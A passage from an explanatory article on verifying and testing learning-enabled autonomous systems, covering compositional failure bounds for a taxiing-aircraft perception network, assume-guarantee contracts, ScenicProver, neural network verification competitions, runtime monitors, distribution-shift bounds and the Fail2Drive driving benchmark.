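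A bound of 74% per section is nearly useless as evidence of safety, but it directs attention to the left turns. Watson and colleagues suggest that an operator could restrict the car to tracks without them. They also warn against taking the error probabilities literally, because both case studies use highly simplified models. In the race-car model, for example, the controller always knows which kind of section it is in.

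### What adding dusk requires

Suppose developers have summaries for bright and dark conditions and now want to include dusk. They need to take three steps:

1. **Collect new data.** They need dusk images from each of the 15 safe states, labelled with the aircraft's true position and heading. With 300 images per state, or 4,500 in total, a mistake that never appears in a given state could still have a probability of up to about 1%.
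2. **Calculate a new summary.** They run TaxiNet on the images, build a Markov chain for dusk and calculate its *A* and *b*.
3. **Check the invariant again.** They need to show that dusk also meets both requirements of the any-order rule.

The bright and dark summaries stay the same. Once the dusk summary exists, developers can analyse any known sequence, such as bright, then dusk, then dark, by combining the three. Calculating all the summaries for the original aircraft study took about 80 seconds on a laptop, so most of the work is likely to be collecting and labelling images.

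For the third step, developers can first test dusk with the existing *φ* and *ε*. If dusk passes, the earlier checks still hold. If it fails, they need a new condition and must check every scenario against it, including the old ones.

The two-state example shows why. Let the original scenario stand for daylight, and add this invented one for dusk:

| Starting state | Finishes in state 1 | Finishes in state 2 | Error |
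|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| State 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Starting from (0.7, 0.3), a system that survives dusk is in state 1 with probability 0.61/0.8, or about 76%, which exceeds the 70% limit. Raising the limit for state 1 to 80% makes the condition invariant for both scenarios. But the system can now enter daylight with an 80% chance of being in state 1, so the worst error probability for daylight rises from 0.17 to 0.18. The shared *ε* must also cover dusk, so it becomes 0.20, and the bound for two rounds rises from 31.1% to 36%.

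To judge whether a new condition needs its own model, Peper and colleagues collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely its probabilities are to fall within the ranges in their original interval model. If this is very likely for dusk, for example, the existing model may be adequate.

They calculate this separately for each cell and recommend using the median, because cells with little new data can give misleadingly low scores. However, the median can be good even when almost half of the cells match poorly. For a taxiing aircraft, these could include the outermost positions, where a mistake is most likely to take it off the taxiway.

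### Reusing simulated road segments

Watson and colleagues need a model with a limited number of states. Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, apply a similar idea directly to simulated driving. They recorded 1,000 runs on each of four types of road: a straight, a curve, an intersection and a roundabout. They then used these recordings to estimate how a neural-network driver would perform on routes that combined them. (*ScenicProver* (2025) instead divides the system itself into components.)

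A car that enters an intersection after driving down a straight may be going faster or pointing in a different direction than a car at the start of a separate intersection test. Pomalapally and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling. If cars finish the straight at 50 kilometres per hour twice as often as intersection tests begin at that speed, each test that begins at that speed counts twice.

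They can also handle requirements that depend on earlier events. One specification allows at most one near-stop on the whole route, so the method tracks whether the car has already nearly stopped before it enters the next segment.

Pomalapally and colleagues compared their estimates with 1,000 direct simulations of each complete route, for seven kinds of route and four specifications. The 28 estimates differed from the simulation results by an average of 3.9 percentage points. The worst estimate was 42.6%, compared with 31.0% from direct simulation. They attribute this error to differences between how cars left one segment and how the recorded runs of the next one began. Weighting cannot correct an estimate if none of the recorded runs starts in a relevant state, so they varied the runs' starting speeds and headings to overlap with those of cars leaving the previous segment.

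For routes with a fixed order and a specification that forbids unwanted behaviour, the method overestimated the chance of success in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 7.8 percentage points. In the tenth, the two results were almost identical. Unlike an any-order bound, these estimates can therefore make a system look safer than it is.

Reusing recordings saves time mainly when there are many routes to test. Pomalapally and colleagues compared this method with direct simulation, giving each 15 minutes of simulation per route and splitting the time for reusable recordings among the four segments. The two methods were about equally accurate, but the same recordings can be used for every route, while direct simulation has to start again for each one.

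### Where the inference can fail

An expert has to decide which conditions to include. The bound for bright and dark scenarios in any order does not cover fog, because neither set of images was chosen to represent it. The categories can also be too broad. If the dark images include both heavy cloud and night, the dark model has the same weakness as the pooled one and may underestimate the danger of a trip made entirely at night.

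The method also assumes that conditions change suddenly. Each aircraft scenario keeps the light constant for 20 steps and then switches to the next condition. A real sunset is gradual, and Watson and colleagues leave continuous changes to future work. Developers could divide the evening into several short scenarios, but each would need its own data. They cannot assume that performance at dusk falls between that in bright light and that in darkness, because a low sun can cause glare and long shadows that occur in neither condition.

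The any-order bound covers every sequence of conditions chosen without regard to the aircraft's state, but not sequences in which the next condition depends on that state. For example, an aircraft that drifts to the right might enter the shadow of a building because it has drifted. This dependence can raise the chance of failure. Suppose the aircraft fails scenario P 20% of the time from state 1 and never from state 2, while the reverse holds for scenario Q. If both states are equally likely and the scenario is chosen without regard to state, the chance of failure is 10%. If state 1 always leads to P and state 2 always leads to Q, it is 20%.

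Developers can cover it by dropping *φ* and setting *ε* to the highest error probability from any state in any scenario. For the aircraft, this probability is 82.9%, so the bound is 97.1% after two scenarios.

Finally, Watson and colleagues treat the counted probabilities as exact. In Cleaveland and colleagues' braking experiment, a model that did this never included the observed crash rate in its predicted range. Small errors also matter more over long sequences. If the true *ε* is 2% instead of 1%, the bound for 50 scenarios rises from 39.5% to 63.6%.

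The prediction that the race car will never fail on a straight track is especially sensitive to this, because it holds only if the network can never make a perception mistake that could cause a crash. The researchers tested the network on 1,000 simulated observations for each state and type of section. A mistake that never appeared among them could still have a probability as high as 0.3%. If such a mistake caused a crash in 0.3% of straight sections, the car would have about a 26% chance of crashing within 100 sections.

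Using intervals instead of single estimates would address the sampling error. The developers would then have to find the worst *A* and *b* that the intervals allow, and the any-order bound would become even looser.

### Models that leave behaviour undecided

A Markov chain built from counts gives zero probability to anything that never occurred in the data. A *modal transition system*, which Kim Larsen introduced in the late 1980s, can leave such behaviour undecided. Engineers label each transition "must" if the final system has to include it, or "may" if it is optional.

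*A Generic Approach to Quantitative Verification* (2022) gives the example of an email system that must receive a message and then deliver it. Before delivery, it may scan the message for viruses or decrypt it. In a finished system, the designers have settled every such choice, so no "may" transitions remain.

Engineers can refine this kind of model as they learn more. If a new scenario requires virus scanning, they change the scanning transition from "may" to "must". If a new rule forbids automatic decryption, they delete the decryption transition. They can also combine two partial models using an operation described in *Weighted Modal Transition Systems* (2012), whose result allows exactly the systems that satisfy both.

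Refinement only narrows the existing choices, so a proof that every system allowed by the model is safe still holds after engineers refine the model. Adding dusk to the taxiing model, by contrast, introduces new behaviour, so the developers have to check the invariant again. They would also need a new proof for a modal transition system if dusk allowed a transition that the original model had excluded.

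Software can sometimes fill in behaviour that example scenarios leave out. *Synthesizing Finite-state Protocols from Scenarios and Requirements* (2014) describes a method for designing communication protocols, the rules by which computers exchange messages. The designer provides scenarios that include all the protocol's states but not all the transitions between them, and the software adds transitions until the protocol meets its requirements. This works because the designer is free to decide what the protocol should do, but TaxiNet already exists, so developers have to measure how it behaves at dusk.

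The two kinds of model also differ in how they represent mistakes that never appeared in the data. TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in its original data, so the Markov chain gives that mistake a probability of zero. A modal transition system would label it "may", and a model checker could then determine whether the mistake can lead to an accident, but not how likely that is. Testing more images could prove that the mistake is possible, if even one of them showed it, but could never prove that it is impossible.

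## Combining proof with tests and checking assumptions in operation

The aircraft's steering controller is easier to reason about than TaxiNet because it is a short program, and engineers can work out its output for every possible estimate. They can therefore prove what the controller does, test TaxiNet and combine the results. The combined claim holds only while TaxiNet behaves as assumed, so they also need to check that assumption during operation.

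### Joining two contracts

Suppose a car drives towards a stationary obstacle at up to 10 metres per second. It needs 10 metres to stop and must stop at least 5 metres from the obstacle. A network estimates the distance from a new picture every tenth of a second, and the controller brakes fully whenever the estimate is 16.1 metres or less. Each component has a contract:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
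|---|---|---|
| Perception | The car is driving in dry daylight | Every estimate is within 0.1 metres of the true distance |
| Controller | Every estimate is within 0.1 metres of the true distance | The car stops at least 5 metres from the obstacle |

The controller's contract follows from arithmetic. The car moves at most 1 metre between pictures. If it starts more than 16 metres from the obstacle, it is still at least 15 metres away when the camera takes its first picture from within 16 metres. The estimated distance is then at most 16.1 metres, so the car brakes and stops at least 5 metres from the obstacle.

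The perception contract guarantees exactly what the controller's contract assumes, so if both contracts hold, the car stops in time in dry daylight. This is called *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Because the proof about the controller involves no images, it remains valid if developers replace the network with another that satisfies the same contract.

The permitted error can vary from place to place. Mitra and colleagues describe methods that consider only perception contracts strong enough for the safety proof, then choose the one that best fits the recorded data. If no contract both supports the proof and fits the data well enough, engineers can narrow the operating conditions and try again. Researchers used this approach to find the ranges of ambient light and sun angle in which an automated landing system is safe.

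### Adding failure probabilities and multiplying confidence levels

The system-level claim can fail only if at least one contract fails. If contract *i* fails in a run with probability at most *pᵢ*, then

probability that the system fails ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + …

This holds even if the contracts tend to fail together. A proved contract contributes zero. If the perception contract held in all of 3,000 random test runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.1% on its failure probability at 95% confidence. If the other contracts are proved, the same limit applies to the whole system.

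Now suppose the brakes also need testing, and 300 clean runs bound their failure probability at 1% with 95% confidence. The total bound is 1.1%, but the confidence is lower because both bounds have to be correct. If the two sets of tests are independent, the confidence is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90.3%. Without independence, it is at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.05, or 90%.

With ten tested contracts, engineers need 99.5% confidence in each to keep 95% overall, which takes about 77% more clean runs per contract.

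The tests must also measure how often the contract fails over a whole run. If the failure probability is 0.1% per picture, the probability of at least one failure in a run of 300 pictures could be up to 30%, and this camera takes 300 pictures in 30 seconds.

### ScenicProver

*ScenicProver* describes a program that automates this bookkeeping. The program builds on Scenic, a programming language for describing random environments, such as a road with a certain probability of rain. Engineers define each component by its inputs, outputs, sensor readings and actions. The component's internals can be readable code or a neural network that nobody can interpret.

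The contracts are written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time that uses words such as "always", "next" and "implies". One requires full braking to follow whenever the measured distance falls below a danger threshold.

The program accepts three kinds of evidence. It can run a fixed number of simulations and calculate a lower confidence bound on the probability that a contract holds. It can check a proof using Lean 4, software that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. Engineers can also enter an assumption with a stated probability and confidence level, for example from a manufacturer's specification. The program combines the evidence and prints a tree that traces the final claim back to each test, proof and assumption.

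The main case study is an emergency braking system that must keep a car more than 5 metres from the one ahead. A radar, a laser sensor and a camera each measure the distance, and the system uses the median. The study assumes that the radar is accurate to within 0.1 metres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is equally accurate when there is no rain or snow. The camera's accuracy is not guaranteed. The median of three numbers lies between any two of them, so if the radar and laser are both accurate, the median is too, whatever the camera reports.

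These conditions covered 35% of the scenarios, so the researchers could spend all eight hours of simulation on the other 65%. They compared this approach with testing the perception system across all the scenarios.

| | Tests everywhere | Proof for 35%, tests elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Valid simulated runs | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Runs with too large a distance error | 220 | 197 |
| Runs counted as correct without simulation | 0 | 1,876 |
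| Lower bound for perception | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Assumed reliability of the brakes | 99% | 99% |
| Lower bound for the whole system | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The last row follows from adding the failure probabilities of perception (4.41%) and the brakes (1%), which leaves 94.59%. Both results have 99.8% confidence, because the perception tests and the brake assumption each have 99.9%. The combined method achieved a better bound in 15 minutes than testing everywhere did in eight hours.

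More testing would not improve the result much, because only 0.84 percentage points of the remaining 5.41% come from statistical uncertainty. Observed perception errors account for 3.57 points and the brakes for 1 point. A perception error is also not necessarily dangerous. If the car had stayed more than 5 metres away in all 3,594 runs of the first method, counting those runs directly would have given a bound of about 99.8%. Dividing a system into contracts can therefore weaken the guarantee if the contracts are stricter than safety requires.

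The second case study compares the method with direct testing of the whole system. A simulated drone had to fly along a wall in wind without coming within 1 metre of the wall or the floor. Direct testing gave 1,752 runs without a failure, which put the probability of success at 99.61% or higher, with 99.9% confidence. A proof that relied on assumptions about the sensors and the drone's response to commands covered 53% of the scenarios. The researchers simulated 1,738 runs in the remaining scenarios, again without a failure, and the lower bound on success rose to 99.81%. The upper bound on the failure probability fell by about half because the tests only had to cover about half of the scenarios.

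The braking proofs took significant time to write by hand, while the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. Lean checked both sets, so their validity does not depend on how they were written.

Both studies model sensors as formulas that add random errors to the true values, so neither tested a real perception network. The bounds apply to the simulated systems and depend on the sensor assumptions. If the radar and laser specifications were wrong in 2% of the scenarios covered by the braking proof, the system's failure probability could be 0.7 percentage points higher than stated.

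Another claimed advantage of the method is that developers who change one component need new evidence only for that component. This is true of proofs but may not hold for test results. For example, a new controller that follows other cars more closely would use the sensors at distances that were rare in the old perception tests, so the failure rate measured in those tests may no longer apply.

### Proving properties of the network itself

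*Neural network verification* programs can prove that a network's output stays within given limits for every input in a defined region, even if the region contains infinitely many inputs. They calculate bounds on the output and, if these are too loose, divide the problem into smaller cases.

For example, a network might take one input *x*, between −1 and 1, and output ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each term is between 0 and 1, so adding their upper limits shows that the output is at most 2, which doesn't prove that it never exceeds 1.5. But if the program splits the input range at zero, one term is always zero in each half, so the output is at most 1.

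Researchers compare these programs in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven programs on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 programs on 30 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving the required property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, which its developers built with Claude Code in two months, solved 3,108.

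The largest network had 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Others were far smaller, including two vision transformers (a common modern design for image recognition) with about 70,000 parameters each.

Size is only one source of difficulty. One network in the competition classified 85.4% of ordinary test images correctly. For 60.3% of the images, α,β-CROWN proved that the classification would stay correct if every pixel value changed by up to 2/255 of its range. For another 14.3%, it could neither prove nor disprove this within 1,000 seconds.

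The programs can also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues want the programs to eventually produce proofs that other software can check.

A more basic limitation is that the region of all realistic images has no agreed definition. A region that lets each pixel value in a recorded picture vary slightly includes random speckles that no camera would produce, but leaves out the same scene an hour later, when the shadows have moved. Even regions based on camera movement can be tiny. One set of problems in the competition considers movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of around 0.00025 degrees.

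Researchers can define a larger region by replacing the camera with a generative network, which produces an image from a few numbers. One problem set in the competition uses such a network for the taxiing aircraft. Its four inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The program can check the steering command for every combination of inputs within chosen ranges. The proof covers every image the generator can produce from inputs in those ranges, but engineers must show separately that real cameras produce only similar images. For example, the proof does not cover images that include the aircraft's shadow if the generator never produces them.

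### Verifying a substitute for a driving system

A complete driving system is too large for these methods, so Li, Qin and colleagues, in *QUANTIVA* (2024), verified a small substitute. They studied InterFuser, one of the learned autopilots that failed easier cases in the tests described earlier. Their method has four steps:

1. Describe a scenario by up to 12 values, such as another car's speed, the fog and the height of the sun.
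2. Run the autopilot in simulation and record its smallest distance to any other road user.
3. Train a small neural network, with two layers of 50 units, to predict that distance from the scenario's values.
4. Compare the predictions with a random sample of runs, and let *λ* be the largest error.

If *f*(*x*) is the predicted distance in scenario *x*, a verification program then tries to prove that *f*(*x*) − *λ* is at least 0.2 metres, the required distance, for every *x* in the chosen ranges. The result carries over to the autopilot except where the prediction error exceeds *λ*. To limit such cases to a proportion *ε* of scenarios, with confidence 1 − *η*, the sample must contain at least

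(2/*ε*) [ln(1/*η*) + 1]

runs. For a limit of 1% and 99.9% confidence, this is 1,582 runs.

The researchers tested nine cases from five kinds of scenario. In two, one with emergency braking and one with a pedestrian walking ahead, they proved that the substitute met the distance requirement over the full ranges. In three others the proof failed, but the car never came too close in the sampled runs, a weaker result they call "PAC safe". They found failures in the remaining four cases, which involved a car cutting in, a pedestrian crossing and another car running a red light.

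They then spent 14 days searching for failures in the braking and pedestrian-following cases. In one PAC-safe case they found six failures in 3,150 runs, including one in which the car came within 2 centimetres of the pedestrian. This is consistent with a guarantee that permits failures in 1% of scenarios. All six were outside the part of that case where the proof had succeeded.

Counting failures can give a tighter bound on the failure probability than the proof does. If 1,582 random runs contain no failure, the exact bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.44%, less than half the 1% from this method. The substitute is more useful for showing where the autopilot has little margin and where its behaviour is hard to predict. Large prediction errors led the researchers to three faults that ordinary collision tests might miss. InterFuser stopped for distant red lights, stopped for a nonexistent one,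 and braked repeatedly at the same stop line.

Each case took 390 hours on average, almost all of it spent running simulations. The researchers sampled weather and traffic values uniformly, so the 1% is a share of their chosen ranges and does not estimate how often the autopilot would fail on real roads.

### The weakest assumption that keeps the aircraft safe

The earlier methods begin with a claim about the network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center, Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing, works in the opposite direction. It calculates what the rest of the taxiing system needs from the network, as follows:

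1. Engineers model the controller and the aircraft's movement, and allow the network to produce any estimate at any time.
2. Software finds every sequence of events that takes the aircraft off the taxiway or beyond the heading limit.
3. It removes the true positions and headings from these sequences, because the aircraft cannot observe them directly in operation.
4. It rejects any sequence of estimates that could lead to an error, and keeps all the others.

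The result is the *weakest assumption*, which permits every sequence of estimates guaranteed to keep the modelled aircraft safe, including many inaccurate ones.

In the simplest version, the model divides position into left, centre and right, and heading into left, straight and right. The aircraft starts at the centre, heading straight. If a wrong estimate makes it turn left, it enters the left part of the taxiway while heading left. Going straight would then take it off the taxiway, and another left turn would exceed the heading limit, so the next estimate must cause a right turn. Only three of the nine possible estimates do this, and two of those are wrong but still keep the aircraft safe.

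Engineers can use the weakest assumption as a *runtime monitor*, a program that checks a system while it operates. The monitor follows the estimates and raises an alarm as soon as their sequence violates the assumption. It needs only seven states in this version, and 301 when the model divides the taxiway into 101 positions. Generating the larger monitor took 82 seconds.

The seven states correspond to the seven safe combinations of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach. The monitor in effect calculates the aircraft's position from its starting point and the commands it has received. If wind or a slippery surface moves the real aircraft differently, the calculated position will be wrong and the guarantee will no longer apply.

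The researchers also calculated how often the monitor would raise an alarm, using Păsăreanu and colleagues' method of modelling TaxiNet's errors. The probability of an alarm approached 100% as runs became longer, but more slowly for a more accurate network. The monitor makes the modelled system safe by interrupting unsafe runs, so it cannot make a poor network useful.

### Monitoring conditions and unfamiliar inputs

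A monitor can also check whether a system is still within its operational design domain, most simply by comparing measurements with stated limits. The proof for the simulated drone assumes good satellite reception and a horizontal wind of at most 6 metres per second, so a real drone with the same contract would need to measure both. Some assumptions are harder to check. The braking proof applies only if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and measuring that width is itself a perception task.

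Requirements on a machine's own behaviour can be easier to monitor. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for capturing space debris, whose developers wrote 20 requirements on things such as collisions, contact points and force. Monitors detected faults that the developers had deliberately introduced, both in simulation and on a physical test rig. The physical tests also revealed hardware limitations that had not appeared in simulation.

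A detector of unfamiliar inputs scores how much each input differs from the training data and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also causes more false alarms.

Even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms when unfamiliar conditions are rare. Suppose they occur in one journey in 1,000, and a detector recognises 95% of them but also raises an alarm on 5% of ordinary journeys. Only about 2% of its alarms would be genuine. Rates for single pictures can be even more misleading. At ten pictures per second, a false-alarm rate of 1% per picture means one false alarm every ten seconds on average.

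Let *p* be the probability of a failure in familiar conditions, *u* the probability of unfamiliar ones, *d* the detector's success rate, *a* the total probability of an alarm and *r* the probability that the response to an alarm fails. Even if the system fails every time the detector misses unfamiliar conditions,

probability of a failure ≤ *p* + *u*(1 − *d*) + *ar*.

For example, suppose *p* is 0.1%, *u* is 1% and *d* is 90%, the monitor raises false alarms on 2% of familiar journeys, and the response fails 1% of the time. The bound is then about 0.23%, compared with 1.1% without a monitor.

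*d* is usually the least certain number, because testers measure it on unfamiliar inputs they have chosen, and it may be much lower for kinds of input they did not think of. If *d* were 30%, the bound would rise to about 0.82%.

### Missed changes and safe responses

A monitor cannot detect a change that leaves no trace in its measurements. If black ice looks like a wet road, a camera-based monitor will not raise an alarm, even though the car now needs much more than 10 metres to stop. A sensor that measures wheel slip could detect the ice, but perhaps only after the car has started braking.

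A monitor also cannot check a perception contract directly, because it would need the true distance, which the car is trying to estimate. As Mitra and colleagues explain, engineers can instead use the contract to calculate a range for the true distance from the estimate. If the estimate is 20 metres and the contract limits the error to 0.1 metres, the true distance is between 19.9 and 20.1 metres as long as the contract holds, and the controller can prepare for the worst value in that range.

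An alarm also does not determine what the system should do next. Stopping is often reasonable for a car, but InterFuser's unnecessary stops left the car standing in the middle of the road. A drone cannot safely switch off its motors in the air.

Engineers have to design a *fallback*, a safer way of operating after an alarm, and show that it works in the conditions that caused the alarm. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone that inspects underground mines, where it has no satellite navigation and may lose its radio signal. Its fallback is to retrace its path and land. The developers studied the dangers of this response, including collisions with the mine's walls and equipment and, in the worst case, a fire or explosion. They then tested the fallback in a laboratory and a mine simulator.

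A fallback is guaranteed to work only under its own assumptions. The mine drone's return may depend on having enough battery power, a clear path and working sensors. The alarm must also come early enough. In the braking example, the car needs 15 metres to stop at the required 5 metres from the obstacle, so a monitor that first detects a perception failure at 12 metres is too late.

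## What tests cannot show about new kinds of environment

Proofs, monitors and fallbacks all depend on assumptions about the conditions a system will meet. Assumptions about a kind of condition that the tests never included need support from outside the tests.

### Two worlds with the same test results

Suppose developers test a delivery robot in 1,000 buildings, none of which has a revolving door. The robot might handle revolving doors perfectly or get stuck in them every time, and the test results would be the same in either case. Any rule that uses only those results to predict how the robot handles revolving doors would make the same prediction in both cases and be wrong in one. To rule out either case, the developers need a reason beyond the test results.

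If the developers draw buildings from a source with no revolving doors, they will never find one, however many buildings they test. More tests would help if revolving doors were merely rare, because a large enough random sample would probably include one.

As with unseen classes of scenario, the new kind of building could raise the failure probability by up to the probability that the robot encounters it in use. The tests provide no information about how likely that encounter is, or how often the robot would fail there.

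Every method of inferring performance in new kinds of environment from test results needs an assumption that rules out a system passing its tests but failing in those environments. Random sampling relies on the conditions of use resembling those of the tests. Coverage relies on the system behaving similarly in cases that have similar descriptions, and a Markov chain model relies on including every possible transition.

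### No-free-lunch theorems

Computer scientists have proved general versions of this argument, called *no-free-lunch theorems*. In the best-known version, every prediction method has the same average accuracy on unseen cases when all possible worlds are weighted equally.

If ten scenarios remain untested and the robot can either pass or fail each one, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of outcomes are consistent with the test results. The robot fails any particular untested scenario in 512 of them. If all 1,024 combinations are equally likely, it has an even chance of failing that scenario, no matter how many tests it has passed.

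The theorem gives every possible world equal weight, which is an unrealistic assumption. Under it, a robot that had avoided a red chair and a blue chair would have an even chance of hitting a green one. Real environments have regularities that learned systems can exploit, so prediction is still possible. However, the theorem does imply that successful prediction depends on these regularities as well as on data, so developers need grounds for believing that the relevant ones extend to the new environment.

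### What a limit on the shift buys

Developers can extend a test result to different conditions if they can limit how different those conditions are. One measure is the *total variation distance* between the distribution in testing, *P*, and the one in use, *Q*:

*d* = the largest value of |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)| over all events *A*.

If *A* is the event that the system fails, this definition immediately gives

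failure probability in use ≤ failure probability in testing + *d*.

The same bound holds for the average of any failure score between 0 and 1. If the tested failure probability is one in a million and the distance is 0.001, the bound is 0.001001, or about one in 1,000. The true failure probability could be that high if 0.1% of runs in use are of a new kind and the system fails in all of them.

Beyond a certain point, more testing does little to lower the bound on failure probability in a new environment. By the rule of three, 3,000 runs without a failure limit the failure probability under test conditions to about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Adding a fixed allowance of 0.1 percentage points for the change of environment gives a bound of 0.2% in use. Three million runs without a failure would lower that bound only to 0.1001%, because more testing does not reduce the allowance.

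A different assumption gives a better result when familiar scenarios become more or less common. If no scenario is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, the failure probability is at most ten times as high, or one in 100,000 in this example. But this assumption excludes new kinds of scenario, which never occur in testing.

### Distributionally robust bounds

A *distributionally robust* bound covers every distribution within a chosen distance *ρ* of the tested one:

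worst-case risk = the largest average failure score under any *Q* with distance(*Q*, *P*) ≤ *ρ*.

The meaning of the guarantee depends on the measure of distance.

| Measure | Changes it allows | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Any change in up to a proportion *ρ* of cases, including new kinds | The bound can never be lower than *ρ* if the new cases might all fail |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Changes in how often possible test scenarios occur | A new kind of scenario makes the divergence infinite |
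| Wasserstein distance | Moving scenarios a limited average distance, such as shifting a camera | Needs a limit on how quickly performance changes with distance |

With a tested failure probability of one in a million and a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most 0.001, the worst-case failure probability is about one in 4,400. This bound is tighter than the total variation bound of one in 1,000, but it does not cover anything the tests could not have included.

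The Wasserstein measure can cover new scenarios that are close to tested ones. Suppose a robot's failure probability rises by at most 2 percentage points for each centimetre that its camera moves. If cameras in use are on average half a centimetre from their tested positions, the failure probability rises by at most 1 percentage point. But the developers must justify this 2-point limit, and a finite set of tests cannot rule out a sharp rise in failure probability between two tested positions.

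The size of the shift is usually unknown before release because measuring it requires data from use. Developers can compare summaries, such as the proportions of rain, night driving and freeway driving. But the total variation distance between the summaries is never greater than the distance between the full distributions, so it gives only a lower limit on the shift, while the guarantee requires an upper limit. For example, two datasets could have the same proportions of all three conditions even if only one contained road works.

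Waiting for enough data removes much of the benefit. To be 95% confident that at most one run in a million is of a new kind, developers would have to observe about 3 million runs in use without finding one. If the system did not fail in those runs, developers could conclude directly, with the same confidence, that it fails in at most one run in a million.

### When software can detect unfamiliar inputs

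Developers who cannot limit the shift can try to detect unfamiliar inputs and stop the system in time, but this also requires assumptions. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang (2024) proved that reliable detection is impossible in several settings and identified conditions that make it possible.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) studied a program that learns only from familiar examples and must then decide whether each new input is familiar. They distinguished two forms of success. In *uniform* learning, developers can calculate in advance how many examples are enough for a chosen accuracy and confidence level. In *non-uniform* learning, the program eventually reaches that accuracy, but the number of examples needed depends on distributions the developers do not know.

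| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | Impossible in general | Impossible in general |
| A gap of known minimum size separates them | Possible | Possible if familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| They never overlap, and one group has a sufficiently smooth probability density | Possible | Possible if familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
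| They never overlap, and familiar inputs form a convex region | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
| As above, and familiar inputs also have a probability density | Possible | Impossible, even in a region of limited size |

The two-worlds argument also applies to the first row. Any finite set of familiar examples could have come from infinitely many worlds, and a new input may be familiar in some of those worlds and unfamiliar in others.

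A known gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs solves this problem. If unfamiliar inputs are always more than a distance *τ* from familiar ones, any input within *τ* of a recorded example must be familiar. The program can accept those inputs and reject all others. At first it will reject many familiar inputs by mistake, but it will reject fewer as it collects more examples.

Covering the familiar inputs can take billions of examples. Suppose these inputs are spread evenly through a ten-dimensional cube whose sides are 10*τ* long. Each example covers a ball of radius *τ*, so covering 99% of the cube takes at least 3.9 billion examples. A camera image has far more than ten dimensions, although software can reduce that number.

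Garov and Chaudhuri also proved a no-free-lunch theorem for detection. If arbitrarily large sets of inputs could be divided between familiar and unfamiliar in every possible way, and the probabilities within each group are unrestricted, then no number of examples fixed in advance is enough. They suggest that detectors often work in practice because real data and the usual benchmarks have favourable properties. Developers still need a reason to expect those properties in the next environment, since they cannot confirm from familiar examples that a gap separates those examples from unseen inputs.

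### Fail2Drive

Researchers can measure how much a change matters by testing the same system with and without it. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) provides 100 pairs of short driving routes in the Carla simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same road, traffic and destination, but one contains a standard Carla scenario and the other an altered version, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. The altered routes cover 17 new classes of scenario.

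They tested seven learned driving systems, running each with three random seeds.

| System | Success on standard routes | Success on altered routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
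| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |

The paper's headline figure, an average fall of 22.8%, is the mean of the relative changes. In absolute terms, average success fell 15 percentage points, from 63% to 48%. *BLUE* (2026), a paper on another driving system, gives the same formula for relative change on the benchmark.

PlanT 2.0 had the highest success rate on the standard routes but fell below TransFuser++ on the altered ones. It receives the true positions of surrounding objects from the simulator, so poor vision cannot explain its failures. In one roadworks scenario, removing the traffic cones but leaving the large warning sign reduced its score from 100 to 0. The standard tests could not show whether it avoided obstacles in general or only changed lanes when it detected cones.

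TransFuser++ had a similar weakness. It scored 33 in a scenario with road works and 0 when the researchers removed the main warning sign. In another test, they blocked the road with a wall, usually one printed with a picture of a road. The scores of the four strongest systems all fell from about 100 to 0. TransFuser++ failed to stop even though it also has lidar, which measures the distance to a wall whatever picture is on it.

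The four strongest systems lost an average of 7.2% of their combined score for driving quality and success when the cause for slowing down or stopping looked different but the required action was familiar. They lost 53.6% when the change required unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

The researchers also extended a rule-based driver to handle the new scenarios, and it succeeded on 95.3% of the altered routes. This shows that the tasks were possible, but not that rules generalise better, because the researchers wrote the extra rules for these scenarios. They also chose changes likely to expose weaknesses, so the results do not estimate how often the systems would fail on real roads.

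### General-purpose robots under changed conditions

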